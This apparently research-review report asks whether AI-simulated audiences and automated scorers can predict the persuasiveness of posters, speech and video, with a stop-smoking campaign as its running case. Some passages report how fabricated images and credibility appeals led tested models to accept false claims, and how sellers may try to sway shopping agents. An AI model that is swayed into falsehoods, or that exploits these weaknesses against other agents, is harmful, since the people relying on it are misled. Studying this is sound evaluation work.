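Poster A scores higher than Poster B in both versions, although B produced stronger agreement. Timing affects the score more than strength does because only ratings of 4 and 5 count as convinced, so strength is always 0.8 or 1. Early persuasion matters if people will see a poster only once, but a department that wants smokers to stay off cigarettes may prefer B. The formula also ignores everything after the first success, so a simulated smoker who agrees at turn 2 and changes back at turn 4 scores the same as one who stays convinced.

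### What persuaded the models

The averages below are calculated from the published scores of six models and use the logarithmic discount. The adversarial row is based on answer probabilities, and the other rows are based on agreement ratings.

| Type of dialogue | Text | Text and caption | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Subjective and behavioural | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
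| Adversarial | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Images raised every model's score in all three groups. But in the first two groups, a written caption produced more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit may come from extra information rather than from the visual input. The caption produced less than a third of the gain in the adversarial group, which is better evidence that the picture itself mattered.

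A higher score doesn't always mean that persuasion succeeded in more conversations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding images to false claims raised the score from 0.18 to 0.22, while the share of conversations in which it accepted the falsehood fell from 36% to 31%, though it gave in sooner when it did. Images made Llama 4 Maverick more vulnerable on both measures, and its share rose from 17% to 56%.

#### Stubbornness

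To vary stubbornness, the researchers told the model that Tom had a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of favouring his usual option. They report that images weakened the effect of a strong preference, but this is true only in relative terms. Between the 30% and 90% settings, the average score fell by about 0.10 for text and images alike. This was a 39% drop for text and a 25% drop for images, because the image score started higher.

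Another problem with the 30% setting is that it describes Tom as already leaning towards the new option. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played his assistant at this setting, it got the maximum score of 1.00 from text alone, so the score mostly reflects the instructions. The phrasing also affected results in a small trial, where "a 70% chance of favouring" an option changed the models' answers as intended, but "a preference of 70/100" had almost no effect.

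#### Strategy

For the commercial and subjective dialogues, the researchers classified messages by six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, worked best overall. Its average agreement rating in commercial dialogues was 4.48 with images and 3.65 with text, compared with 3.50 and 2.85 for appeals to authority.

With false claims, images helped appeals to credibility and logic but not to emotion. The average probability measure for credibility appeals rose from 0.078 with text to 0.125 with images, while for emotional appeals it was 0.076 with text and 0.078 with images. Fabricated infographics may work on a model because they look like evidence. The cigarette-pack experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that feelings were central to how pictures affected smokers. That experiment used true warnings rather than false trivia, so the two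 results don't conflict directly, but the department shouldn't assume that a picture works on a model for the same reason it works on a smoker.

### The case for simulated audiences

A model audience has the obvious advantage of scale. With 450 scenarios, three versions, six models and three trials of each, the design allows about 24,300 conversations. A research team could repeat all of them whenever a new image generator came out.

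A simulated audience can also be reset between messages, which is impossible with people. Someone who has seen the poster will remember it when they hear the voice message, so researchers have to compare different people, whose differences add noise. With a model, researchers can start each trial from the same description and the same opinions, so they can test two posters on an identical audience. Repeated trials can then detect a difference that would take thousands of smokers to find.

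The ethical advantage may matter most for dangerous material. Developers need to know whether a model can produce convincing medical falsehoods with matching fake photographs. Showing these to thousands of people could leave some of them misinformed, even if the researchers corrected the claims afterwards. Testing on a simulated persuadee avoids that risk, and a company can do it before release.

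### Measuring the message or the model

These precise measurements describe the model that plays the audience, so the score may reflect how easily that model is persuaded. In the commercial dialogues, text alone convinced GPT-4o in 97% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31%. With false claims the order was reversed, with GPT-4o at 10% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36%. The messages came from the same collection, so the choice of the model being persuaded largely determined how persuasive they seemed.

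Newer models also differ in how they respond to persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested written persuasion between AI agents. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 had an estimated effect of −0.30 on Gemma 4 and exactly zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In another, its effect on Gemma 4 was +0.67. A model whose response never changes is useless for comparing posters, because every poster gets the same score.

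The advantage of images also depends on the role the model plays. Images raised GPT-4o's score by 0.148 when it played Tom, but lowered it by 0.014 when it acted as Tom's assistant and had to respect his preferences. For Llama 4 Maverick, the advantage fell from 0.091 to 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its advantage. A smoker looking at a poster is more like Tom than like his assistant, but an effect that can nearly disappear when the instructions change is a poor basis for claims about people.

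Text can even override the visual evidence in a model's answer. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports that a coherent but false story made almost all of the tested models abandon the visually obvious answer about a picture of a moving train. Most of them still answered according to the image when it showed a kite, where the visual evidence was simpler.

A model that is too easily persuaded could still rank messages correctly, and the six models in MMPersuade responded to persuasion strategies in broadly similar ways. In the commercial dialogues, all six responded most to reciprocity and least to authority. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them can't replace a comparison with people.

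The objection also doesn't apply if the model is the audience of interest, because the model's own susceptibility is then the right thing to measure. AI agents now choose products for people, and a seller may try to influence the agent. Qiu and colleagues have since revised their paper under the title *Seeing is Believing?*. The revised version presents the work as a test of persuasion between agents and scores the choices that models make through function calls. *Visual Persuasion*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, edits product photographs to find which changes affect a model's choices.

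### Comparing the image advantage with people

Images seem to affect models much more than video affects people, because Wittenberg and colleagues found only a small advantage for political video over text. But the size of the gap is hard to establish, and in relative terms there may be none, since video moved people about twice as far as text did, while images raised the models' commercial score by only about half.

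These ratios aren't comparable either, because MMPersuade has no control conversation. Suppose six turns of small talk would be enough to make a model drift towards agreement and score 0.20. The real effects in the commercial dialogues would then be 0.08 for text and 0.23 for images, making images almost three times as effective. Without a control, nobody can tell which ratio is right. The studies also compared different media on different topics, and one used a single exposure while the other used several turns.

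The results for false claims are harder to reconcile. Images more than doubled the models' average score, the largest relative gain of the three groups. Yet when Barari, Lucas and Munger showed people invented scandals, a headline was about as convincing as a fake video. If that holds for other falsehoods, a developer who relied on simulated persuadees would overestimate the danger of fake images compared with fake text. Models might still rank a set of posters in the same order as people would, but testing that would require showing the same posters to both.

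### Giving the simulated audience a personality

A department might get more realistic answers by describing a particular smoker to the model. Such a description, called a persona, can be a line or two, or a long record of someone's answers. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) gives an example for testing adverts, in which the model reads a person's past survey responses, including where they live, their education and how they would split $5 with a stranger. It then has to answer as that person.

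*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du et al., 2026) tested personas in written conversations. The simulated clients debate an opinion, seek psychological help or respond to an everyday request, such as one for a lift to the airport. For the debates, a language model built each persona from the browsing habits and writing style of a real user of Reddit's Change My View forum. The AI persuader can't see the persona and has to work out what the client is like.

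The forum records whether each user changed their mind, so the researchers could check the simulation. They removed the user's last reply from a real conversation, had the simulated client write a replacement, and used a model judge to score how persuaded the client seemed. They used the AUC to measure how well these scores separated the conversations that had changed the user's mind from the rest.

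| Last reply written by | AUC |
|---|---|
| The real user | 96.0% |
| Simulated client with a persona | 66.9% |
| Simulated client without a persona | 60.5% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The persona helped only a little. The judge could nearly always recognise a change of mind in the real user's words, so most of the error came from the simulated client. It often gave in when the real person hadn't, or held out when the person had.

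Han and colleagues also asked five people to write their own profiles and debate an AI, then had simulated versions of them debate the same AI. Across 50 conversations, the persuasion scores for the real and simulated people had a rank correlation of 0.45. The researchers consider this support for using simulated clients in place of people. But the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.65 if the conversations were independent, and it is probably wider because each person contributed several. Some topics may also be easier to win than others, which would produce a correlation even if the profiles had no effect.

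Letting the AI persuader read the client's profile raised its persuasion score by 18% on average. That profile is also the simulated client's instructions, so the persuader could read what the client had been told to do. The increase therefore doesn't show that personal data makes AI more persuasive to real people.

Personas based on real people can still overstate how much those people would change. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compared such personas with human participants in a study of pro-environmental behaviour. In one comparison, scores rose 7.5 points more for simulated versions of real people than for the humans, and 11.1 points more for wholly invented people. The effects went in the same direction for all three groups. Gemini's simulated viewers of the *CogenPVG* videos showed a similar exaggeration, in what remains the closest comparison of simulated and real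 attitude change for video. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) makes the comparison for text by giving models the same arguments that people on Change My View had read. No one seems to have published an equivalent for still images.

### Simulated viewers against real ones

The largest check on video, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers how stimulating people find videos, not whether the videos persuade them. In the study, 673 US adults each watched two short Instagram videos and rated their emotional arousal, dramatic impact and novelty. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predicted each participant's ratings from the same videos, with sound, and a profile of that person.

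Agreement between a participant and their simulated counterpart was 0.14 for both models, compared with 0.29 between two humans. A perfect match would score 1. A random stranger's rating would therefore predict a viewer's rating of a video better than a model given the viewer's age, income, education and taste for excitement. Giving the models three worked examples raised their agreement to 0.23 and 0.19. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini's to 0.07 and didn't change Qwen's.

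Some of Gemini's error would be easy to correct. Its average rating was 2.66, compared with 3.51 for people, and this measure of agreement penalises a constant shift even if the order is right. Gemini's ratings had an ordinary correlation of 0.38 with people's, so it may be more useful for ranking videos than its agreement score of 0.14 suggests. Qwen's main fault was rating almost everything near the middle of the scale.

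The researchers then gave each simulated viewer someone else's profile. Gemini's agreement fell to 0.02, while Qwen's hardly changed, at 0.12, so Qwen apparently made little use of the profiles. Both models' ratings also showed a difference between younger and older viewers that the human ratings didn't, and understated a real difference between men and women.

In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) found that personas can remove human differences almost entirely. In one test, people chose between two ways of splitting a subtitle across lines. Some chose the more natural split in 23% of trials and others in every trial, but their personas nearly all made the same choices. All the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, but only 52% of English viewers did. Every persona preferred two lines. A department that simulated light smokers, heavy smokers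 and teenagers could likewise get three similar answers and wrongly conclude that one video suits them all.

The models predicted a person's choices better when given examples of that person's own behaviour. Given ten of someone's subtitle choices, they predicted the other twenty about as well as a simple formula using the same ten. Adding the persona to those examples made no difference.

Chen also distinguishes between asking a model to play a person and asking it to predict how people will perform. Fourteen models that were told they had severely blurred vision still named objects in clear photographs almost perfectly. But when three of the most capable were asked to estimate how accurately people with that eyesight would do, their estimates captured 80% to 98% of the real loss in accuracy. For persuasion, this suggests asking a model what share of smokers a poster would persuade, instead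 of telling it to be a smoker. However, the estimates had large errors on some visual illusions, and identifying which ones required human data.

Speech has had the least testing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that breaks a persuader's message into parts, updates an estimate of the listener's beliefs and writes the listener's next reply. The study also included conversations with people. Twenty-four of them talked aloud with an AI, whose arguments persuaded them more than control conversations did. But they could read a transcript as they listened, and software converted their speech to text before the AI replied. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a simulated listener would respond differently to a worried voice than to a bored one.

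## How well do the scores hold up against human judgments?

Disagreement among people limits how closely a score can match their judgments, and people agree very little about how persuasive an image is. *PVP* measured agreement within each message using Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters. The average was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Sorting the ratings into low, middle and high bands didn't improve agreement.

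This figure probably overstates the disagreement. Suppose one smoker rates three posters 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 7, 8 and 9. They put the posters in the same order, but none of their ratings match, so kappa shows no agreement. Lee and colleagues estimated 0.151 for the same dataset, which is higher but still low.

Some messages divide people more than others. With the three bands, agreement was 0.37 for "Do not visit dangerous countries" and −0.23 for "Tell ROTC students they look cool" (ROTC students are training to be military officers). The *PVP* researchers consider this variety central to the dataset, because people with different values should respond differently, but it also limits how well any single score can match people's judgments.

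### The ceiling on agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images that all raters respond to, rather than from personal taste or chance. Suppose the reliability of one person's rating is 0.3. Two people's ratings of the same images would then correlate at about 0.3. The correlation between a score and the ratings would be

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

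The true correlation is what the correlation would be if neither measure contained noise. For a perfect score, the true correlation and the score's reliability are both 1, so its correlation with one person's ratings, which have a reliability of 0.3, can be at most √0.3, or about 0.55.

Averaging several people's ratings raises this ceiling, because what they share stays the same while their individual differences partly cancel out. With four people, the individual part of the variation shrinks from 0.7 to 0.7/4, or 0.175. The reliability of their average is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.175), or 0.63. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for k people whose individual ratings have reliability r:

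reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = (4 × 0.3) / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.63

The ceiling is now √0.63, or 0.79.

| People averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

If the reliability of one rating were only 0.151, a department would need about 24 people per poster to raise the ceiling to 0.90.

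The same scorer can therefore look good or bad depending on how many people's ratings the researchers averaged. A scorer that correlates at 0.40 with the average of four people's ratings would correlate at only about 0.28 with one person's. Dividing each figure by its ceiling, known as correcting for unreliability, gives about 0.5 in both cases and makes results from different studies easier to compare. The correction can also overstate how well a scorer agrees with people. If researchers used a small sample and estimated the reliability of one rating at 0.15 instead of 0.3, the 0.28 correlation would be corrected to 0.72.

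A scorer that accounts for who is viewing can exceed these limits, because some of the disagreement is stable personal taste. Suppose 30% of the variation in ratings is common to everyone, 40% is lasting taste, and 30% would change if the same people rated the images again next week. A scorer that perfectly predicted both the common part and each person's taste could reach a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84, with individual ratings.

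Finding the real split requires people to rate the same images twice. *PVP* did repeat three images for each message to catch careless raters, but it chose very good or very bad ones, which people probably rate more consistently than ordinary images.

### What filtering for agreement costs

Researchers can increase agreement by discarding images that people disagree about. Park and Kim kept 562 of *PVP*'s 28,454 images, or 2%, and Lee and colleagues kept about 1,030 of its 14,161 AI-generated images, or 7%. At those rates, one to four of the health department's fifty posters would remain.

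Lee and colleagues kept only the clear cases because they wanted labels that didn't depend on individual viewers' tastes, which makes sense for an early study of how models reason about images. But accuracy on those images is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest. A scorer that judged 75% of the clear cases correctly and guessed on the others would judge only 52% of all images correctly. That assumption is pessimistic, but a test on clear cases can't rule it out. When Park and Kim added images with weaker agreement, GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell from 77% to 69%.

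Filtering also hides differences between viewers. Park and Kim tested 220 combinations of a personality trait or value with an image feature, to see whether the feature mattered more to some people than to others. Only one remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But an image that appeals only to some personalities will tend to split its four raters, so the filter would already have removed it.

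Some images also pass the filter by luck. Suppose 30% of all ratings are between 0 and 2, and 20% are between 8 and 10. If the four raters' scores were independent, all four would still fall in the same extreme band for about 1% of the images (0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴). That is about 276 images, nearly half of the 562.

These shares are invented, but they would fit Park and Kim's own check, in which new annotators matched 77.8% of the original labels. If half the labels were coincidences, new annotators would match about half of those and, at best, all of the others, for a total of about 75%. Asking new people to label the filtered images, as Park and Kim did, is a good way to find out how much of the agreement is coincidence.

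When people disagree about an image, researchers could instead have the scorer predict the share of viewers who find it persuasive. If half of smokers find a poster convincing, the scorer could then correctly predict 50%, whereas a label of "persuasive" or "not persuasive" would be wrong for half of them.

### Do people's ratings predict persuasion?

Even a scorer that predicted ratings perfectly would be useful to the department only if highly rated posters persuaded more people. The *PVP* researchers defend using ratings by citing earlier image datasets that did the same and published evidence that supports self-reports as a proxy for behaviour. They also point out that tracking behaviour for 596 messages would be impractical and intrusive. For example, researchers would have to watch people for a long time to find out whether they had stopped sharing their account numbers on social media.

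The practical argument justifies not measuring behaviour for every message, but researchers could still measure attitude change for a few. The published evidence is also less direct than it seems. One work the researchers cite is a meta-analysis of whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour, which doesn't show whether a highly rated image changed anyone's intentions.

*PVP*'s ratings were also partly hypothetical, because the survey told people to assume they didn't already practise the behaviour. Someone who had never smoked would have had to imagine being a smoker and whether the picture might persuade them to quit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ratings of effectiveness may overestimate persuasion because of hypothetical questions like this, or because people give socially desirable answers. It therefore used the outcome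 from each study that was closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour.

#### O'Keefe's review and the replies

Health campaigns often choose between draft adverts by asking people which seem most effective. Daniel O'Keefe's 2018 review of this practice covered 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

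Noise in the experiments makes ratings look less accurate than they are. If one message is more persuasive than another by 0.1 standard deviations, and 100 people see each, the better message will come out ahead in only about 76% of such experiments. Even a perfect method of choosing messages would therefore seem wrong about a quarter of the time. But noise can't fully explain O'Keefe's results, because even if it weakened a strong positive correlation, the average over many studies should still be clearly above zero.

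Cappella (2018) replied in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Meets the Requirements of a Reliable, Valid, and Efficient Measure of Persuasiveness* that people measure length with anything from a ruler to a laser, and that a coarse tool is good enough for many tasks. This is a fair defence of using ratings to reject terrible posters. It is less helpful for choosing between good ones, where the differences may be too small to show up in the ratings.

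Defenders of ratings also cite a 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. It found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes across 40 results, after correcting for unreliability. This correlation shows that people who rate a message highly tend to have more favourable attitudes. It does not contradict O'Keefe, who addressed a different question. The department wants to know whether posters with higher ratings persuade more people, which the correlation does not show.

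O'Keefe explains the difference in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, using invented data. Here is a smaller example. Six smokers each see one of two posters, rate it, and then say how much they want to quit.

| Smoker | Poster seen | Rating of the poster | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 4 | 5 |
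| 6 | B | 6 | 7 |

Ratings and the wish to quit correlate at 0.83 across the six smokers. But Poster A has the higher average rating (5 versus 4), while Poster B has the higher average wish to quit (5 versus 4). A department that relied on ratings would choose the wrong poster, despite the strong correlation.

This could happen if smokers who are already close to quitting like most anti-smoking posters, while committed smokers dislike most of them. The first group would then give higher ratings and quit more often even if no poster had any effect.

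*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, another 2007 paper, argues that perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion. In two surveys of about 200 people each, a statistical model with that causal order fitted better than one with the reverse. However, this is still evidence about differences between people rather than about which of two messages works better. Because the answers were all given at one time, the model also can't easily rule out that something else, such as being ready to quit, caused both.

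#### What a trial of anti-vaping adverts found

A later randomised trial included both ratings and a measure of persuasion. For three weeks, 1,514 US teenagers watched either government adverts against vaping or plain control videos with neutral facts about it. The teenagers who saw the adverts gave their videos higher ratings for discouraging them from vaping than the control group gave theirs, by 0.89 standard deviations. At the end of the trial they were also less open to vaping than the control group, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. The adverts did better on both measures, but the gap in ratings was about five times the gap in openness to vaping.

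The trial also compared adverts about health damage with adverts about addiction. The health adverts were rated 0.21 standard deviations higher. Teenagers who saw them were 0.05 standard deviations less open to vaping than those who saw the addiction adverts, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So although the ratings distinguished real adverts from dull videos, we can't tell from this trial whether they identified the better set of adverts.

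The wording of the question matters too. Teenagers' answers about whether the adverts put them off vaping predicted their later openness to it better than their answers about whether the adverts were convincing or grabbed their attention. *PVP* asks how strongly an image motivates the viewer, which resembles the question about being put off vaping.

Most choices between competent messages probably resemble the choice between the two sets of adverts. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that choosing one design over another typically has an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.10). The design that is more persuasive on average also isn't reliably more persuasive in a new case. This is a problem for any scorer that gives a poster points for having particular features.

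#### From ratings to scores

Software trained on ratings adds another possible source of error. Suppose a scorer's results correlate at 0.8 with ratings across a set of posters, and the ratings correlate at 0.4 with attitude change. The correlation between the scores and attitude change could then be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.87. It equals the product of the two correlations, 0.32, only if the scores have no connection with attitude change except through the ratings. The only way to find the actual correlation is to compare the scores with attitude change directly.

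*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared models' judgments of text arguments from the Change My View forum with whether people said the arguments had changed their minds. The two agreed only slightly, with a kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. People might also find it hard to predict when a stranger will change their mind, so this doesn't show that the models are worse judges than people. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that agrees with human ratings can also predict persuasion.

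### Other ways a score can mislead

Small panels, like those behind *PVP* and CAP, are an obvious weakness. A simple check is to split a larger group of raters in half at random and see whether both halves rank the posters similarly. If they don't, the ratings are too noisy to show whether a scorer works.

A panel from one country may also have tastes that people elsewhere don't share. *PVP*'s raters were all Korean, although GPT-4o based the messages on the work of US government departments. The researchers reasonably say that Korean ratings add variety to a field dominated by English and Chinese data, but a scorer trained on them still learns from only one country's raters.

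A British department could test this by having British people rate some of the same images. Suppose the average ratings from four people have a reliability of 0.63 in each country. If the British and Korean averages also correlate at 0.63, the two countries agree as closely as the noise in the ratings allows. If they correlate at only 0.30, correcting for unreliability gives an estimated true correlation of 0.30/0.63, or 0.48, and the department shouldn't rely on the Korean ratings.

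Almost all the ratings come from a single viewing. Raters for *PVP* saw up to 54 images and completed three questionnaires in about 24 minutes, so they spent less than half a minute on each image. A shocking photograph might score well after one brief viewing but have little effect by the tenth. To check, researchers could randomly assign some people to see each poster once and others to see each one every day for two weeks, then compare how the two groups rank the posters.

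Other errors come from scorers that respond to the wrong quality of the image. In the shortcut Lee and colleagues described, for example, a model treats a relevant object as proof that the image is persuasive. The department could test for this by reversing the message. It could show a model a picture of a man smoking on a balcony and ask separately how well the picture would persuade people to quit smoking and how well it would persuade them to start. If both scores are high, the model is probably detecting only that the picture is about smoking.

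Beauty and production quality need a different check, because a well-made poster may really be more persuasive. Researchers could make two versions of a poster that differ only in quality, for example by giving one a blurred photograph and clumsy lettering. They would then score both and show each to a separate, randomly assigned group. If the worse version scores much lower but the groups' attitudes hardly differ, the scorer gives too much weight to polish. The same method works for a voice message with and without background hiss, or a video with smooth and jerky movement.

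### When the score becomes a target

A score is less trustworthy once people use it to choose or improve messages. Suppose a department scores fifty posters, the scores correlate at 0.5 with how persuasive the posters really are, and the department picks the poster with the highest score. That score will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, but the poster's true persuasiveness will typically be only about 1.1 above, because the highest score is partly luck.

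Training an image generator to get high scores is riskier, because the generator can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The models that Park and Kim examined favoured images with people in them more than human raters did. A generator trained on those models' scores might put a person in every poster, which would raise the scores even if the posters became no more persuasive. The 0.5 correlation might also no longer hold, since it came from posters that nobody had designed to get high scores. Testing some of the generator's posters on people at several points during training would show whether people's reactions were improving along with the scores.

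#### *PVP*'s image generator

*PVP* builds a generator and evaluates it with the paper's own scorer. The generator reads a message and a viewer's values, then writes a description that an image generator could turn into a picture. The paper compares three language models in this role.

| Model writing the descriptions | Average score (0–10) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on *PVP* | 4.77 | 2.37 |
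| GPT-4o-mini | 4.59 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 2.41 |

The trained model's lead is small compared with the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random description from the trained model would outscore a random one from GPT-4o only about 54% of the time. With thousands of descriptions, even a lead this small could be statistically significant, so chance isn't the main concern.

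The bigger problem is that the scorer was also a version of Llama 3 8B trained on *PVP*. The generator learned from the images that people rated above 8, so it may have learned to write descriptions that this scorer rates highly, whether or not the resulting pictures would persuade anyone. PersuasionBench had a similar problem with its Oracle. The evaluation of *PVP*'s generator used neither finished pictures nor human judgments of the new descriptions, so it can't show whether descriptions that score well would produce persuasive pictures.

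Even if the scorer were unbiased, the lead of 0.32 in the score would predict a lead of only about 0.1 points in people's ratings. This estimate uses the scorer's correlation of 0.25 with individual ratings and assumes that human ratings have a standard deviation of about 3.

The researchers accept that the scorer's agreement with people is limited, but they value it because it always gives the same result. This consistency makes experiments easier to compare, though the results can still be wrong because a consistent scorer also repeats its mistakes.

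Their analysis of the generator's failures has the same weakness. They examined the scorer's own reasons for giving 116 descriptions scores of 0, 1 or 2. The most common reason was that the description didn't fit the message. If the scorer wrongly gave a good description a low mark, they would have counted the error as a fault in the description.

AI also influenced which images people rated. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each image they collected conveyed its intended reason, and rejected 133,556 images from the web and 1,931 from DALL-E that failed this check. In a test on 50 images, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.56 with those of two of the researchers. This agreement is only moderate, so GPT-4o may have rejected some images that people would have found persuasive, and there is no way to tell from the dataset how many.

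Using a different AI model as the final judge reduces the risk of circularity, especially if it was trained on different data. But another automated method isn't enough by itself, because Dementaviciute and colleagues found that even published text methods hardly agree with one another. *CogenPVG* took a better approach. Its judges were human viewers and a model that had played no part in improving the videos.

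### An experiment to test the scores

No published study seems to have compared automated scores with measured attitude change for matched text, images, speech and video. The following design would make this comparison and avoid most of the problems above.

The researchers would choose ten topics and write a script of about 40 words for each, short enough to fit on a poster. For the quitline, the script might explain what happens when someone calls and how much more likely callers are to quit. Five AI systems per medium would each turn every script into a text, poster, recording or 15-second video. The text systems could vary the wording but not the facts. This would produce 200 items (10 topics × 4 media × 5 systems). Items on the same topic would make the same case in every medium.

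The scorers would rate all the items before the experiment, so nobody could adjust the scorers after seeing the results. Their training data would have to exclude the ten topics and the output of at least two of the five systems in each medium. Otherwise a scorer could do well by recognising a familiar topic or a generator's style.

Testing a scorer on messages missing from its training data doesn't show that it works on new topics. *PVP* ran this kind of test and got a correlation of 0.30, slightly higher than the 0.25 in its main test. But it left out six messages from each topic and trained on the others, so the scorer had seen every topic. The dataset also contains both "Install solar panels" and "Install solar panels for home use", and a random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test.

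#### Participants and random assignment

Suppose 8,000 people take part. For each person, a computer randomly picks five of the ten topics and one item to show on each. Everyone then answers the same attitude questions about all ten topics. Each person is in the control group for the five topics on which they saw nothing.

- Viewers per item: 8,000 × 5 / 200 = 200
- Control answers per topic: 8,000 × 5 / 10 = 4,000

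Paying participants $2.90 each, the rate *PVP* paid its raters, would cost about $23,000, excluding recruitment fees. That is a lot for one health department but would be reasonable for a benchmark that many developers could use.

Also asking the attitude questions a week earlier would make the results much more precise. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variance in the later ones. The 200 viewers of each item would then give about as much information as 550 viewers would without the earlier survey.

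This precision limits how well any scorer can match the measured effects. Suppose the true effects of items on the same topic have a standard deviation of 0.1, measured in standard deviations of the attitude scale. With 200 viewers per item and no earlier survey, the measured effects would have a reliability of 0.1²/(0.1² + 1/200), or 0.67, and even a perfect scorer would correlate with them at only about 0.82. Using the earlier survey would raise that limit to about 0.92.

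#### Comparing the scores with the results

The researchers should first compare scores with attitude change among items on the same topic and in the same medium. This matches the department's problem and keeps a scorer from doing well just by giving higher scores to topics on which people are easier to persuade.

Each medium would have 50 items. If the true within-topic correlation between scores and effects were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for one medium would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. That is precise enough to tell a useful scorer from a useless one, but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

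The researchers could then check whether the same score indicates the same persuasiveness in different media. Suppose a model judge gives the videos an average of 8 and the posters an average of 6, but both change attitudes equally. The judge might still rank the videos well against each other, and the posters too, but the department couldn't use the scores to decide between making a video and making a poster.

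A separate group of people should rate how persuasive the 200 items are, and another should rate their production quality. If the quality ratings predict attitude change as well as a persuasiveness scorer does, the scorer adds nothing. The persuasiveness ratings would also provide a new test of O'Keefe's finding that such ratings are a poor guide to which messages work.

Attitude change is the most practical main outcome for an experiment of this size. Suppose 5% of smokers quit without seeing a poster and 6% quit after seeing a good one. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 8,000 smokers for the poster and another 8,000 for the control group, so testing all 200 items would require over 1.6 million people. Researchers could instead measure quitting for the two or three items with the largest effects on attitudes, along with a few that had no effect.
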